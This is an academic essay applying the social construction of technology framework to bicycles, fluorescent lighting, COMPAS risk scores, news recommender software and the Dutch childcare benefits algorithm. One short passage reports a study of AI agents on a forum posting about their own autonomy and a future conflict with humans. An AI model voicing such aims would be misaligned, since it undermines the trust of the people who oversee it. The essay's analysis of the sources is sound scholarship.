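Bijker replied that researchers should explain power rather than use it as an explanation. He asked whether General Electric was more powerful than the utilities. The company overcame their opposition to fluorescent lighting, but only by giving up the efficient lamp. If a researcher decides which side was more powerful by looking at who won, power cannot explain why that side won.

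That is a good objection to careless uses of the word, but Klein and Kleinman can meet it by pointing to resources that existed before the dispute. General Electric had its patents and the utilities had their contact with customers well before April 1939. A researcher who listed these resources first could have predicted that the two would have to compromise and that customers would have little say. The researcher would have done worse with Hygrade Sylvania, a small company that had few of these advantages but quickly took a fifth of the new market. Klein and Kleinman say that the empirical research needed to explore their ideas had yet to be done.

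### Russell on relativism and politics

Stewart Russell had made a related objection in his 1986 reply to Pinch and Bijker in *Social Studies of Science*. Klein and Kleinman quote his demand that an explanation show what groups "are able to do about" an artifact as well as what they think of it. He also thought the method's relativism was bad analysis and bad politics. In passages reproduced by STS Infrastructures (2019), Russell supported the aim of explaining technology as a social product but rejected a neutrality that "holds each view of social reality as equally valid". He wanted researchers to start from a political commitment to alternative technology and to opening its development to people who had no access to it. He observed that some of the best analyses of technologies had come from movements that opposed them.

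Pinch and Bijker replied that they did not seriously disagree with Russell's general approach. Much of his article drew on labor process theory, a Marxist account of how employers use machines to control work. In the extracts from their reply in STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, they say that work on labor process theory had not yet shown how society shapes the content of technology. Russell also objected that their model of variation and selection left out designs that never appeared. They answered that the model could include entirely new departures, provided some social group defined a problem that the technology addressed.

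That condition is a difficulty for peripheral groups. An electricity customer in 1939 who had never heard of the efficient lamp could not define its absence as a problem. A researcher can still include the missing design if somebody else considered it, as the lamp makers had. But Russell's complaint still holds for designs that nobody with access ever considered, because they will leave no trace.

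On politics, Bijker answered that relativism in method does not commit anyone to relativism in ethics. This seems right, if incomplete. A historian can explain the utilities' and the customers' views by the same kinds of causes and still think the utilities treated their customers badly.

Russell's stronger point is about where research should begin. A researcher who tries to be neutral among the views on record will hear mostly from people who kept records. Bijker could write his study because an attorney with a definite purpose had collected the companies' private letters. He sensibly acknowledges the bias of the hearing and relies mainly on the original documents. But a neutral search that began with the trade press would probably have found the Science of Seeing and missed the worry about falling electricity sales. A political starting point can improve the search, as long as the researcher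 is willing to conclude that the accused did nothing wrong.

### Is the context made along with the artifact?

Everyone discussed so far has treated the context as separate from the artifact and able to influence it. Actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, rejects that separation. Its practitioners describe how people and things become linked in a network, and argue that society and technology take shape in the same process. Callon asked researchers to analyze both within one framework and to give nonhuman things a role alongside people. In an account of women's cycling, a heavy skirt that jams the wheel would have a role, as would the rider and the heckler. According to Bijker, Latour also advised researchers to trace how people put the connections together instead of looking for causes.

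The high-intensity lamp fits this view well. The utilities began to argue that offices needed 100 footcandles only after they had agreed on the lamp, so that need can't explain the agreement.

Klein and Kleinman object that if technology and society form a single web, nobody can tell cause from effect. They accept that each influences the other over time, but want researchers to choose a particular date and ask what was affecting what at that point. Bijker's position is between theirs and Callon's. He adopts Callon's principle and writes about "sociotechnical ensembles" instead of artifacts, but he also allows researchers to treat part of the web as a fixed background. In the lamp study, he treated General Electric as given and traced the lamp's development.

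Researchers can often use dates to tell which view suits a case. People objected to women in trousers decades before the safety bicycle existed, so that norm can help to explain the bicycle's design. The standard of 100 footcandles developed along with the lamp, so it cannot explain the lamp's design. A researcher who applies either view to every case will get one of these two wrong.

### When a peripheral group deserves the credit

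Crediting a reform to a group that suffered beforehand requires evidence that the group influenced it. The utilities' success in raising lighting levels is a useful standard because the evidence of their influence is so good. The argument for brighter light followed the agreement by two days, surviving letters show who passed it on, and the high level suited the utilities' need to sell electricity so closely that coincidence is unlikely.

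Timing is the easiest part to check. The rule or norm has to change after the group complained, and it should change faster than it did before. The claim about English cyclists has a problem here, because dress reform was already about fifty years old when the Rover appeared. A historian could check whether the pace changed by counting the trousers and divided skirts in shop catalogs for each year from 1880 to 1910.

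The next step is to trace how the complaint reached somebody who could act on it. For the French exception of 1909, that would mean finding the letter, petition or arrest that made an official think of bicycles. An ally may have passed the complaint on, in which case the group shares the credit. Lady Harberton had a title, a society and a national cycling club behind her, none of which Kitty Buckman could have called on when people shouted at her in the suburbs.

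Rival causes are the hardest to deal with, because the same dates and documents may fit several of them. The best evidence usually comes from comparison. If women's dress changed as quickly in towns where few women cycled as in towns where many did, cycling probably made little difference. The historian only has to show that the change would have been later, smaller or different without the group, and need not rule out every other cause. Sewing machines, for example, could have made new clothes cheap while cyclists gave women a reason to want them.

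The record will often not show how a peripheral group might have influenced a decision. In that case, "unproven" is a fairer conclusion than "no effect", and it is worth searching the papers of whoever made the decision. An official who changed a rule may have kept a file on the people who had been pressing him about it.

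## Applying the steps to algorithmic systems

The steps for studying a bicycle also work for an algorithmic system, such as the software some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. But bicycles had advantages for researchers that software for scoring people almost entirely lacks. Anyone could see where the machine ended, and an 1885 Rover stayed the way its maker had built it. People knew when they were riding a bicycle, and those who disliked bicycles didn't have to buy one.

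### What counts as the artifact

A researcher who studies risk scores in a court can draw the boundary of the artifact in at least four places.

| Boundary | What lies inside it | Groups that come into view |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The formula and the past cases behind it | Developers, academic researchers |
| The score | The model, plus the scale and the cutoffs for "low", "medium" and "high" risk | The company, the county that buys the software |
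| The decision | The score, plus the judge and the rules for using scores | Judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, defendants |
| The whole process | The decision, plus the arrests that produced the data and the effects of jail | Police, crime victims, defendants' families and employers |

A wide boundary includes people the study would otherwise miss, but it also makes causes harder to separate. If more poor defendants stay in jail, the reason could be the formula, the cutoffs, the judge, or bail they can't afford.

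Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, explain why studying the model alone is not enough. A company might guarantee that its scores treat racial groups alike, but judges follow the recommendations only some of the time. If the software recommends release for 100 people in each of two groups, a judge might still release 90 from one group and 70 from the other. Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one technical element and one social one, such as the score and the judge. For a study of peripheral groups, the decision is usually the best place to start, because it directly affects the person. The researcher can then work inward to the formula or outward to the police.

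Even with access to the code, researchers would still need a wider boundary. In *Beyond opening up the black box*, Geiger (2017) tells a composite story about a professor who wanted to change some phrases in the Wikipedia article about them. Geiger, a longtime volunteer editor, explained that the professor should register an account, write on the article's discussion page and add a special tag. A program called AnomieBot would find the tag and put the request in a queue for experienced editors. The program is simple and Wikipedia has a strong open-source culture, but the professor lost interest after hearing how much work this took. The obstacle was the volunteers' way of doing things, which researchers would have missed by studying the code alone.

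The researcher also has to record the artifact's version and date, because a finding about the March version may not hold for the June version. In *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala use the phrase "permanent beta" for digital products that developers release half-finished and keep fixing.

Some changes to an algorithmic system don't alter its code. A county can move a cutoff, or a court can use an old score for a new purpose. Selbst and colleagues imagine a tool that people have agreed to use for releasing more defendants. After a local election, a new government could use the same scores to keep people in jail. The software's version history would not show this change, so the researcher also needs to record when the rules and instructions for using the tool changed.

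### People who don't know about a system, or can't refuse it

Implicated actors may not know that an algorithmic system affects them. Someone whose loan application fails, for example, may not know that software scored it, whereas a villager in 1880 knew when a bicycle went past.

Knowledge also comes in degrees. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, so they probably knew that somebody was assessing them. According to ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, the company behind the questionnaire, Northpointe, derived its scores from 137 questions, which either the defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so a defendant could know about the assessment without knowing how an answer affected the score. Recording what the members of each group know is useful because people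 can only complain about the parts of a system they know about.

Even someone who knows their own score can't tell from it whether the system treats one group worse than another. Finding that out requires comparing thousands of cases, which somebody else usually has to do. The affected people may therefore not see the problem until a journalist or statistician finds it.

Being able to refuse a technology matters because bicycle makers had commercial reasons to listen to nervous cyclists, who might buy a safer machine. A defendant can't choose another court, so their problem can reach the software's maker only through a lawsuit, a newspaper, a legislature or the county that pays for the software. The researcher should trace that route and give little weight to the number of users or complaints, since people who have no choice will still be counted as users of a system they hate.

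People may also work around a technology, as Victorian women did with convertible skirts. Selbst and colleagues point out that one question in the assessment asked how many of a defendant's friends the police had arrested, and that people could easily guess which answer looked better. If enough people lied, the scores would no longer mean what the developers intended. Selbst and colleagues raise this possibility but do not report that it happened.

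### How SCOT reached fair machine learning

Researchers in fair machine learning try to make software that learns from data treat people fairly. Most of them do this by writing a definition of fairness as a formula and building it into the software. Selbst and colleagues, who include computer scientists, a legal scholar and a sociologist, were active in the field themselves. They describe five "traps" that this approach can lead to:

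- **Framing:** modeling only part of the system that has to be fair, for instance the score without the judge.
- **Portability:** moving software from one setting to another, such as from hiring to bail, where its assumptions no longer hold.
- **Formalism:** treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the people around it.
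- **Solutionism:** forgetting that the best solution may not involve technology.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" recommends using SCOT to avoid the Formalism Trap, the mistake of assuming that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. Its clearest example comes from employment law. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a formula based only on outcomes can't tell them apart. People also disagree about what counts as discrimination, and the law changes as they argue about it.

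Researchers can use SCOT to treat each definition of fairness as a solution to some group's problem. An employer who screens résumés with software loses a little time by interviewing an unsuitable candidate, but a suitable candidate whom the software rejects loses the chance of the job. The employer and the candidate therefore have reason to want different definitions. Mathematics can't settle which definition to use, and Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice has to depend on the social context.

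Selbst and colleagues also worry that if designers come to agree that mathematics can define fairness, they may assume that any system with a fairness formula is fair. They call this rhetorical closure, and in the same passage say that it redefines the problem. Pinch and Bijker treated these as two separate ways of ending a debate. Redefinition is the better description here, because a question about justice has become one that a computer can answer.

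Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers could become "accidental kingmakers" by listening mainly to groups they already know. Snowball samples can lead historians to overlook groups in the same way, which makes their histories poorer. The consequences are larger in design because designers may build the omission into the tool. One of the paper's authors told Princeton Alumni Weekly that designers should work with real courts and with groups of offenders, because both would challenge the designers' idea of fairness.

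The paper recommends avoiding closure until the technology addresses the concerns of more groups. That goes further than Pinch and Bijker, who wanted to explain how disputes end and did not recommend when to end them. But courts have to decide cases while researchers argue, so a definition that researchers still dispute can already be fixed for the defendants in those cases. Selbst and colleagues partly address this difficulty by asking first whether to build a tool at all. They mention that courts could instead presume that people facing nonviolent charges should go free until trial, which would make risk scores unnecessary for these defendants.

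In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) extend the five traps from fairness research to robotics and AI safety, the field concerned with AI systems that could escape their designers' control. They describe a central problem in AI safety as whether a system's objective matches the objectives of "relevant humans or humanity as a whole". Someone who uses SCOT would ask who decides which humans are relevant.

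### The dispute over COMPAS

The Broward County software was COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In May 2016, ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe published a paper denying this.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400, 3.75 percent had matching errors.

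COMPAS scores ran from 1 to 10, and Northpointe called 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk", because the company's own guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in them. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. These are its results for the two largest groups:

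| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Had a higher-risk score | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate: higher-risk scores among people who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: low scores among people who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
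| Predictive value: people who reoffended among those with higher-risk scores | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe defended the predictive values, because a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups, roughly 60 percent. The company called the difference in error rates a natural result of unbiased scoring when groups' scores are distributed differently.

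Both sides used the same defendants and the same scores. The 805 Black defendants with higher-risk scores and no new arrest appear in both calculations, once as a share of all Black defendants with no new arrest and once as a share of all Black defendants with higher-risk scores. The two shares are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica itself wrote that 45 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk category were misclassified. The correct figure for that category was 37 percent (805 of 2,174), and for white defendants it was 41 percent.

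### What the arithmetic settles

A smaller example shows why Northpointe and ProPublica could not both have the equality they wanted. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. The first version of a tool has the same error rates in both groups, and the second has the same predictive value in both.

| Version | Group | High scores among reoffenders | High scores among the rest | False positive rate | Predictive value |
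|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 30% | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Equal error rates | B | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 30% | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| Equal predictive values | A | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 30% | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Equal predictive values | B | 14 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 14 of 20 (70%) |

A larger share of group B will not reoffend, so the same false positive rate produces more false alarms in that group, and a high score is less likely to be correct. To bring the predictive value back up to 70 percent, the tool has to give high scores to fewer of the people who will not reoffend. Group B's false positive rate then falls below group A's.

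The general rule follows from counting the people with high scores. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the predictive value. The share of the group that has a high score and reoffends is p × (1 − FNR). The share that has a high score and does not reoffend is (1 − p) × FPR. The second divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, which gives:

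FPR = (1 − FNR) × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. The exception is a tool whose high scores are never wrong, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups. COMPAS's high scores were often wrong. Selbst and colleagues cite Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) for this kind of conflict between definitions of fairness.

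A tool can equalize two of the three measures if the third differs between the groups. In the example, it could keep a predictive value of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 7.5 percent in both groups, but it would then miss about 41 of group A's 50 reoffenders.

Northpointe was right that different reoffending rates produce different error rates, but by the formula they account for only about 16 points of the 21-point gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. If COMPAS had had its overall false negative rate (37 percent) and overall predictive value (61 percent) in both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score after it adjusted for criminal history, age, gender and later reoffending. This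 finding isn't conclusive either, because the adjustment left out many other answers that COMPAS used.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also inflated the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. It therefore distorted the figures behind Northpointe's defense more than those behind ProPublica's accusation, though the conflict between equal predictive values and equal error rates remains.

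### Whose problem counts

A court can't use arithmetic to decide which measure should be equal across groups. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the predictive value. Defendants who won't reoffend are concerned with the false positive rate, the chance that people like them get a high score anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. People later harmed by a released defendant have a stake in the false negative rate, which was much higher for white defendants.

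Northpointe argued that the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. This is true for a single case, because the judge doesn't yet know who will reoffend. But someone in Broward County also had to decide whether to use COMPAS, and that decision should take into account how often its mistakes harm each group. ProPublica described judges as the software's main customers, and Northpointe's defense addressed what those customers need when deciding a case.

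The defendants with false positives are an odd group by SCOT's usual tests. They didn't know they belonged to it, since nobody could identify them until two years had passed without a new arrest. Defendants in jail also had less opportunity to show that a high score was wrong. The members of the group had probably never met or discussed their scores. ProPublica documented how the system affected them, but error rates don't show what they thought of it. They belong on the list of affected people until a researcher has interviewed some of them.

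The arithmetic also uses arrest data without correcting for how police make arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the difference in reoffending rates partly reflects police behavior. The formula still holds, but p then stands for something other than crime. A researcher who had drawn the boundary around the score would have no reason to examine how police make arrests.

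The argument about formulas covered only some of the possible solutions. Northpointe could have published its calculations. Broward County could have raised the cutoff, though ProPublica found that counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk made the disparity larger, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to get a false positive. Judges could have given lawyers a formal chance to challenge a score, which Selbst and colleagues recommend. The county could also have stopped using scores.

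Among people with high scores, 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men, so a high score indicated a lower risk for women than for men. Northpointe already offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The county was the customer, so these women, unlike the buyers of ladies' bicycles, could benefit from a design made for them only if the county chose it.

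The case shows a peripheral group's problem reaching people who design software. Andrus and colleagues say ProPublica's investigation helped stimulate research on fairness in machine learning. However, the reporters found the pattern, rather than the defendants themselves, and the growth of this research is not evidence that COMPAS became fairer.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

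In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) used SCOT's concept of interpretative flexibility to study transparency in generative AI. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers.

The respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including citations, privacy information and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they had used provided each one. Smith and colleagues converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. The average gap was about 35 points for end-users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. When asked directly how well current practice reflected their needs, 28 percent of end-users said very well, compared with 53 percent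 of builders and 49 percent of policymakers.

The three groups wanted much the same things. When they chose what mattered most in an AI tool, accuracy and privacy came first and second in every group. Among the lower priorities, builders cared more than end-users about how the system works, and policymakers cared more than the others about knowing that AI had produced something. These differences are much smaller than the one between the Macho Machine and the Unsafe Machine. The survey found less flexibility in what transparency means than in how well people thought they were getting it.

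Smith and colleagues interpret the gaps as a sign of builders' power over which features exist. That may be right, but they measured what people believed was available, not anyone's influence. Differences in knowledge could explain much of the gap. About 76 percent of builders knew of model cards, documents describing how a model works and where it fails, but only 32 percent of end-users did. Many respondents also couldn't say whether a feature existed (121 of the 400 for independent audits), and the calculation excludes those answers. The results are still useful, because a document that users have never heard of doesn't help them much.

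The figures of 28, 53 and 49 percent describe the 400 people surveyed better than they describe the three populations as a whole. The team recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through its own professional contacts. Most builders came from Prolific according to the main text, but through contacts according to the appendix. All respondents spoke English, about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 lived in countries in the lowest of the three income groups.

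For a study of peripheral groups, the larger problem is that Smith and colleagues chose the groups in advance. To qualify as an end-user, a person had to use generative AI. Someone who lost a job opportunity because an employer's chatbot ranked the applications badly could take part only if they also used such tools, and the survey would then have asked about the tools they used. Smith and colleagues describe end-users as the group that current practice serves worst, but they could compare only the three groups they had chosen. People affected by AI systems they don't use might have reported larger gaps, or they might not have known what to ask for.

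One part of the survey suggests a better way to form groups. All three groups read about a chatbot that answered a question about the location of the magnetic north pole, and they mostly chose the same features as useful. End-users then read about asking a chatbot what might cause a long headache, and the share who wanted a statement of the system's limits rose from 12 to 44 percent. Builders had to choose a model for a product, and the share who picked at least one feature related to oversight and documentation rose from 56 to 77 percent. What people want seems to depend partly on what they are doing, and a builder who asks a chatbot about a headache is an end-user. Researchers could therefore recruit people by situation, including situations in which somebody else is using the AI.

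The meaning of chatbots may vary more than the meaning of transparency. Figueroa-Torres (2024), in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, draws on Pinch and Bijker to describe chatbots as objects of research, commercial tools and intimate companions. A business automating its customer service and a lonely person who wants company plausibly need different designs. To complete the argument as Pinch and Bijker would, a historian would have to show that each meaning led to its own line of products.

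Other recent work mostly starts from SCOT's opposition to technological determinism. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews studies of public attitudes and finds that they vary with the person, the society and the kind of AI. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), about search and other information systems, is closer to Stewart Russell's demand for political commitment. It rejects the idea that an AI future is inevitable and argues that researchers should redesign oppressive systems rather than make them more transparent.

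*How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) studies posts by AI agents on a forum called Moltbook, where 87 posts and replies concern the agents' own autonomy or a future conflict with humans. It is safer to treat these posts as part of the artifact, and to find out what instructions the agents' owners gave them, than to list the agents as a relevant social group. The agents do produce statements about what AI is, but SCOT's groups consist of people and organizations, and people set these agents up.

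### A black box in the making

Most SCOT studies begin after a dispute has ended and work backward. For *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box*, Carillon observed a dispute as it ended. The "black box" in the title is an artifact that people have stopped questioning. From May 2022 to June 2023, he spent one or two days a week at RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, while it introduced software that recommended news articles on its website.

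The project had opponents from the start. Editors had always decided which stories readers saw first, and some of them considered the software a threat to that work. After long discussions, the two sides agreed to put the recommendations at the bottom of the homepage, where few people would see them. Editors then mostly stayed away from the development meetings. A union put up a cartoon in the corridors showing the chief executive introducing a robot as his successor.

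The software broke down four times. Two of the failures were technical and took less than a week to fix. In another, it recommended out-of-date articles, such as one about the launch of a COVID-19 app long after the pandemic had subsided. The most serious failure came after RTBF published articles about a journalist who had killed himself at its headquarters. Beside them, the software recommended only articles about employee well-being and workplace abuse. These recommendations seemed to blame the broadcaster for his death, and staff switched the software off.

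The repairs took months and involved staff across the organisation as well as changes to the code. For the outdated articles, the data team set up a committee with the editors and asked people from all departments to mark how long sample articles would stay relevant, so that the software could learn to do the same. After the articles about the suicide, the team added rules for sensitive subjects and let editors mark an article as "non-recommendable". Editors became more involved and began to request changes themselves. Some wanted the software to recommend local stories, which also helped RTBF meet a requirement in its contract with the government.

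Carillon calls these repairs "patching". Each dealt with a visible fault and brought some opponents back into the project, but none let editors debate whether RTBF should have the software at all. By the end of his fieldwork, people hardly mentioned the software. They used its data to decide when to publish, and had turned their attention to newer projects and to ChatGPT.

Patching is a useful addition to Pinch and Bijker's two ways of closing a dispute. The project's managers divided the editors' original objection into faults they could fix, and the part they couldn't fix dropped out of the discussion. Nobody persuaded the editors that the objection was wrong, and the problem the software was meant to solve stayed the same. Carillon supports this interpretation with remarks from meetings, where managers worried that breakdowns would help their opponents and talked about getting skeptics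 "on board". A more generous reading is also possible, since the editors gained real power to keep articles out of the recommendations.

Carillon's evidence for closure is weaker for the project's opponents than for its supporters. He worked as the "right-hand man" of the data management director, and he acknowledges that most of his material came from supporters and that journalists and unions remain partly in the background. Editors who stopped objecting may have accepted the software, or may have decided that objecting was useless. Carillon also doesn't say whether readers noticed that the software was selecting their news.

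### Closure when the system keeps changing

Smith and colleagues suggest that agreement on transparency in generative AI may be "perpetually deferred", because people use the same system for medicine, schoolwork and almost anything else. A survey at one point in time can't show this. The RTBF case shows that constant change does not by itself prevent closure, since the staff kept altering the software and each alteration made people less likely to question it.

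The two findings are easier to reconcile if the researcher records which questions have closed and which remain open. At RTBF, editors no longer argued about whether a program should choose news, but they could still argue about its settings, such as how long a sports result stayed relevant. A long list of updates can therefore be a sign that the main dispute is over.

The survival of a system also does not prove that it has solved anyone's problem. In *AI innovation at the boundaries*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) followed a generative AI tool in a Finnish public organization for nearly a year and a half and asked how such projects continue when the technology repeatedly fails to do what its promoters promised. They do not use SCOT as their framework, but their question is useful to anyone who takes continued use as evidence of closure.

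A researcher who claims closure about software should give the date, the version and the group, and should check the claim again after any update that changes who gets which result. Suppose the scooter company's program suspends riders who leave scooters across the sidewalk, and blind pedestrians agree in March that it has dealt with the problem. In May the company raises the threshold for suspension from two offenses to five because it is losing customers. It messages the riders about the change, but the pedestrians find out when they start tripping over scooters again.

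## A worked case: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay everything they had received. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. One of the tax authority's tools was a program called the risk classification model, which picked out claims for staff to check.

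Nobody seems to have published a SCOT study of the case, so the analysis below is a new application. The closest work is *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, by Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025). They list the organizations concerned with algorithms in Dutch social security and compare their interests, views and resources. But they want to prevent future harm and don't try to explain how the childcare benefits model took shape.

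### What the model did

The artifact here is the whole decision about a family's benefit, including the model's score, the caseworker who checked the claim and the rules for recovering money. Defining the artifact this broadly allows a researcher to compare the effects of the model with those of the rules.

The best source on the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority's (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) July 2020 investigation into how the tax authority handled applicants' nationality. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit. The state paid it in advance and worked out the exact entitlement later, so a parent who had received too much had to pay some of it back.

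The tax authority began using the model in 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims, then compared each new claim with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare center, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month, caseworkers received the 100 claims with the highest scores to check by hand. The benefits department also described the rule as selecting all claims above 0.8, then adding the next highest. Caseworkers could not see which indicators had raised a claim's score. While checking a claim, they could withhold payment and ask the parent for documents.

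The head of the benefits department told the investigators that the model was supposed to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year. By that account, large repayments worried both the officials who ran the model and the parents who suffered from them.

The score estimated the risk that a claim was incorrect, not the risk of fraud. The tax authority called this work "supervision". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it fraud monitoring, because the tax authority's own policy documents described supervision as a way to find both errors and abuse early. The two names reflect different meanings of the same program. This mattered in practice because a fraudster deserves a penalty, but a parent who has made a mistake needs a correction.

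One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the surviving records show it from March 2016 until October 2018. Not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score alone. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they also had another nationality. Many accounts get this detail wrong, including *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a comparison of disputed AI systems, which describes dual nationality as the risk factor.

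The confusion is understandable, because the tax authority stored Dutch parents' second nationalities and its staff used nationality in other ways when they looked for organized fraud. For example, after a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. The cabinet later admitted that people with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation, which can be true even though the model ignored dual nationality.

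Sources differ on the number of victims. One widely repeated estimate is 26,000 parents between 2013 and 2019, while Amnesty International reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. The tax authority often demanded tens of thousands of euros from a single family.

### The groups and their problems

The table draws mainly on the investigations by Amnesty and the data protection authority. The entry for the courts is based on BTW Media's summary of a second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024.

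| Group | Problem | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers seeking fraud control | Well-known fraud cases made benefits look easy to steal. | Stricter checks and penalties |
| Benefits officials | Parents received advances they were not entitled to, and fraud detection had to pay for itself. | Score every claim, check the riskiest and recover the money |
| Caseworkers | They had to judge a claim without knowing why the model had picked it. | Unknown; in practice they asked parents for documents |
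| Parents | They owed sums they could not pay, for errors that nobody would explain. | An explanation, and time to pay |
| Childcare businesses | The families they served were losing the benefit. | Complaints to the regulator |
| Lawyers | Their clients had no clear reasons to contest. | Presumably, access to the files |
| Journalists | They could not find out how the model worked. | Publicity |
| Members of parliament | At first, fraud; later, the treatment of parents | At first, tougher enforcement; later, an inquiry |
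| Courts | They had to apply a strict benefits law. | They let harsh recoveries stand |
| Regulators | The tax authority was too harsh and used nationality without needing to. | Fairer treatment, limits on the data, and fines |

The ministers' concern arose from what the Dutch press called the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. This was very different from a parent in Rotterdam forgetting to sign a form, but the same department dealt with both, and it had been under pressure to find fraud since 2011.

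The evidence about the caseworkers and the lawyers is limited. Amnesty lists lawyers among the people who raised the alarm, but says little about what they asked for. To complete those rows, a researcher could start with appeal files and interviews with former staff.

Parents were a relevant group for the recovery of benefits, because they knew about the letters demanding money. But they were implicated actors for the model, since hardly any of them can have known that a program was scoring their claims. It also makes sense to split parents by income and nationality, because both affected what happened to them.

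Families who got their money without trouble are another group that is easy to miss. They probably made up most of the 583,000 households, because the system automatically approved claims with low scores. They had no reason to complain, and the investigations contain little about them. If the tax authority had replaced the model with manual checks of every claim, these families would have waited longer and might have objected.

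### How the parents' problem became the state's

The tax authority at first treated the parents' problem as fraud. A caseworker could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. The tax authority could take back the whole benefit because a parent had left a signature off the contract with the childcare center or paid their own share of the cost late. Parents with the fraud label who had received more than €10,000 in a year, or who owed more than €3,000, automatically got a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from paying in installments. When parents asked what they had done wrong, they often got no answer.

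Each parent saw only their own letters, but a childcare business could see what was happening to many families at once. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationality in an Excel file. A daycare center in Almere complained after half of its parents, nearly all of them of foreign descent, had lost the benefit.

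The data protection authority received a tip about second nationalities in April 2017 and opened an investigation. In July the tax authority replied that it had no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits department admitted that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete.

By then others were questioning the state's conduct. The National Ombudsman examined 232 families' cases in 2017 and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated together. An official advisory committee concluded that the benefits department had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee then questioned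 witnesses under oath and called its report *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020).

In Pinch and Bijker's bicycle story, racers accepted the air tire once it solved a different problem. Redefining the problem had the opposite effect in the Netherlands, where it made an accepted practice unacceptable. The question changed from whether a particular parent deserved the money to whether the state was allowed to act as it did. An inquiry could answer the new question without deciding any family's case. But the state had to return to the old question to work out whom to compensate, which is probably one reason compensation has been so slow.

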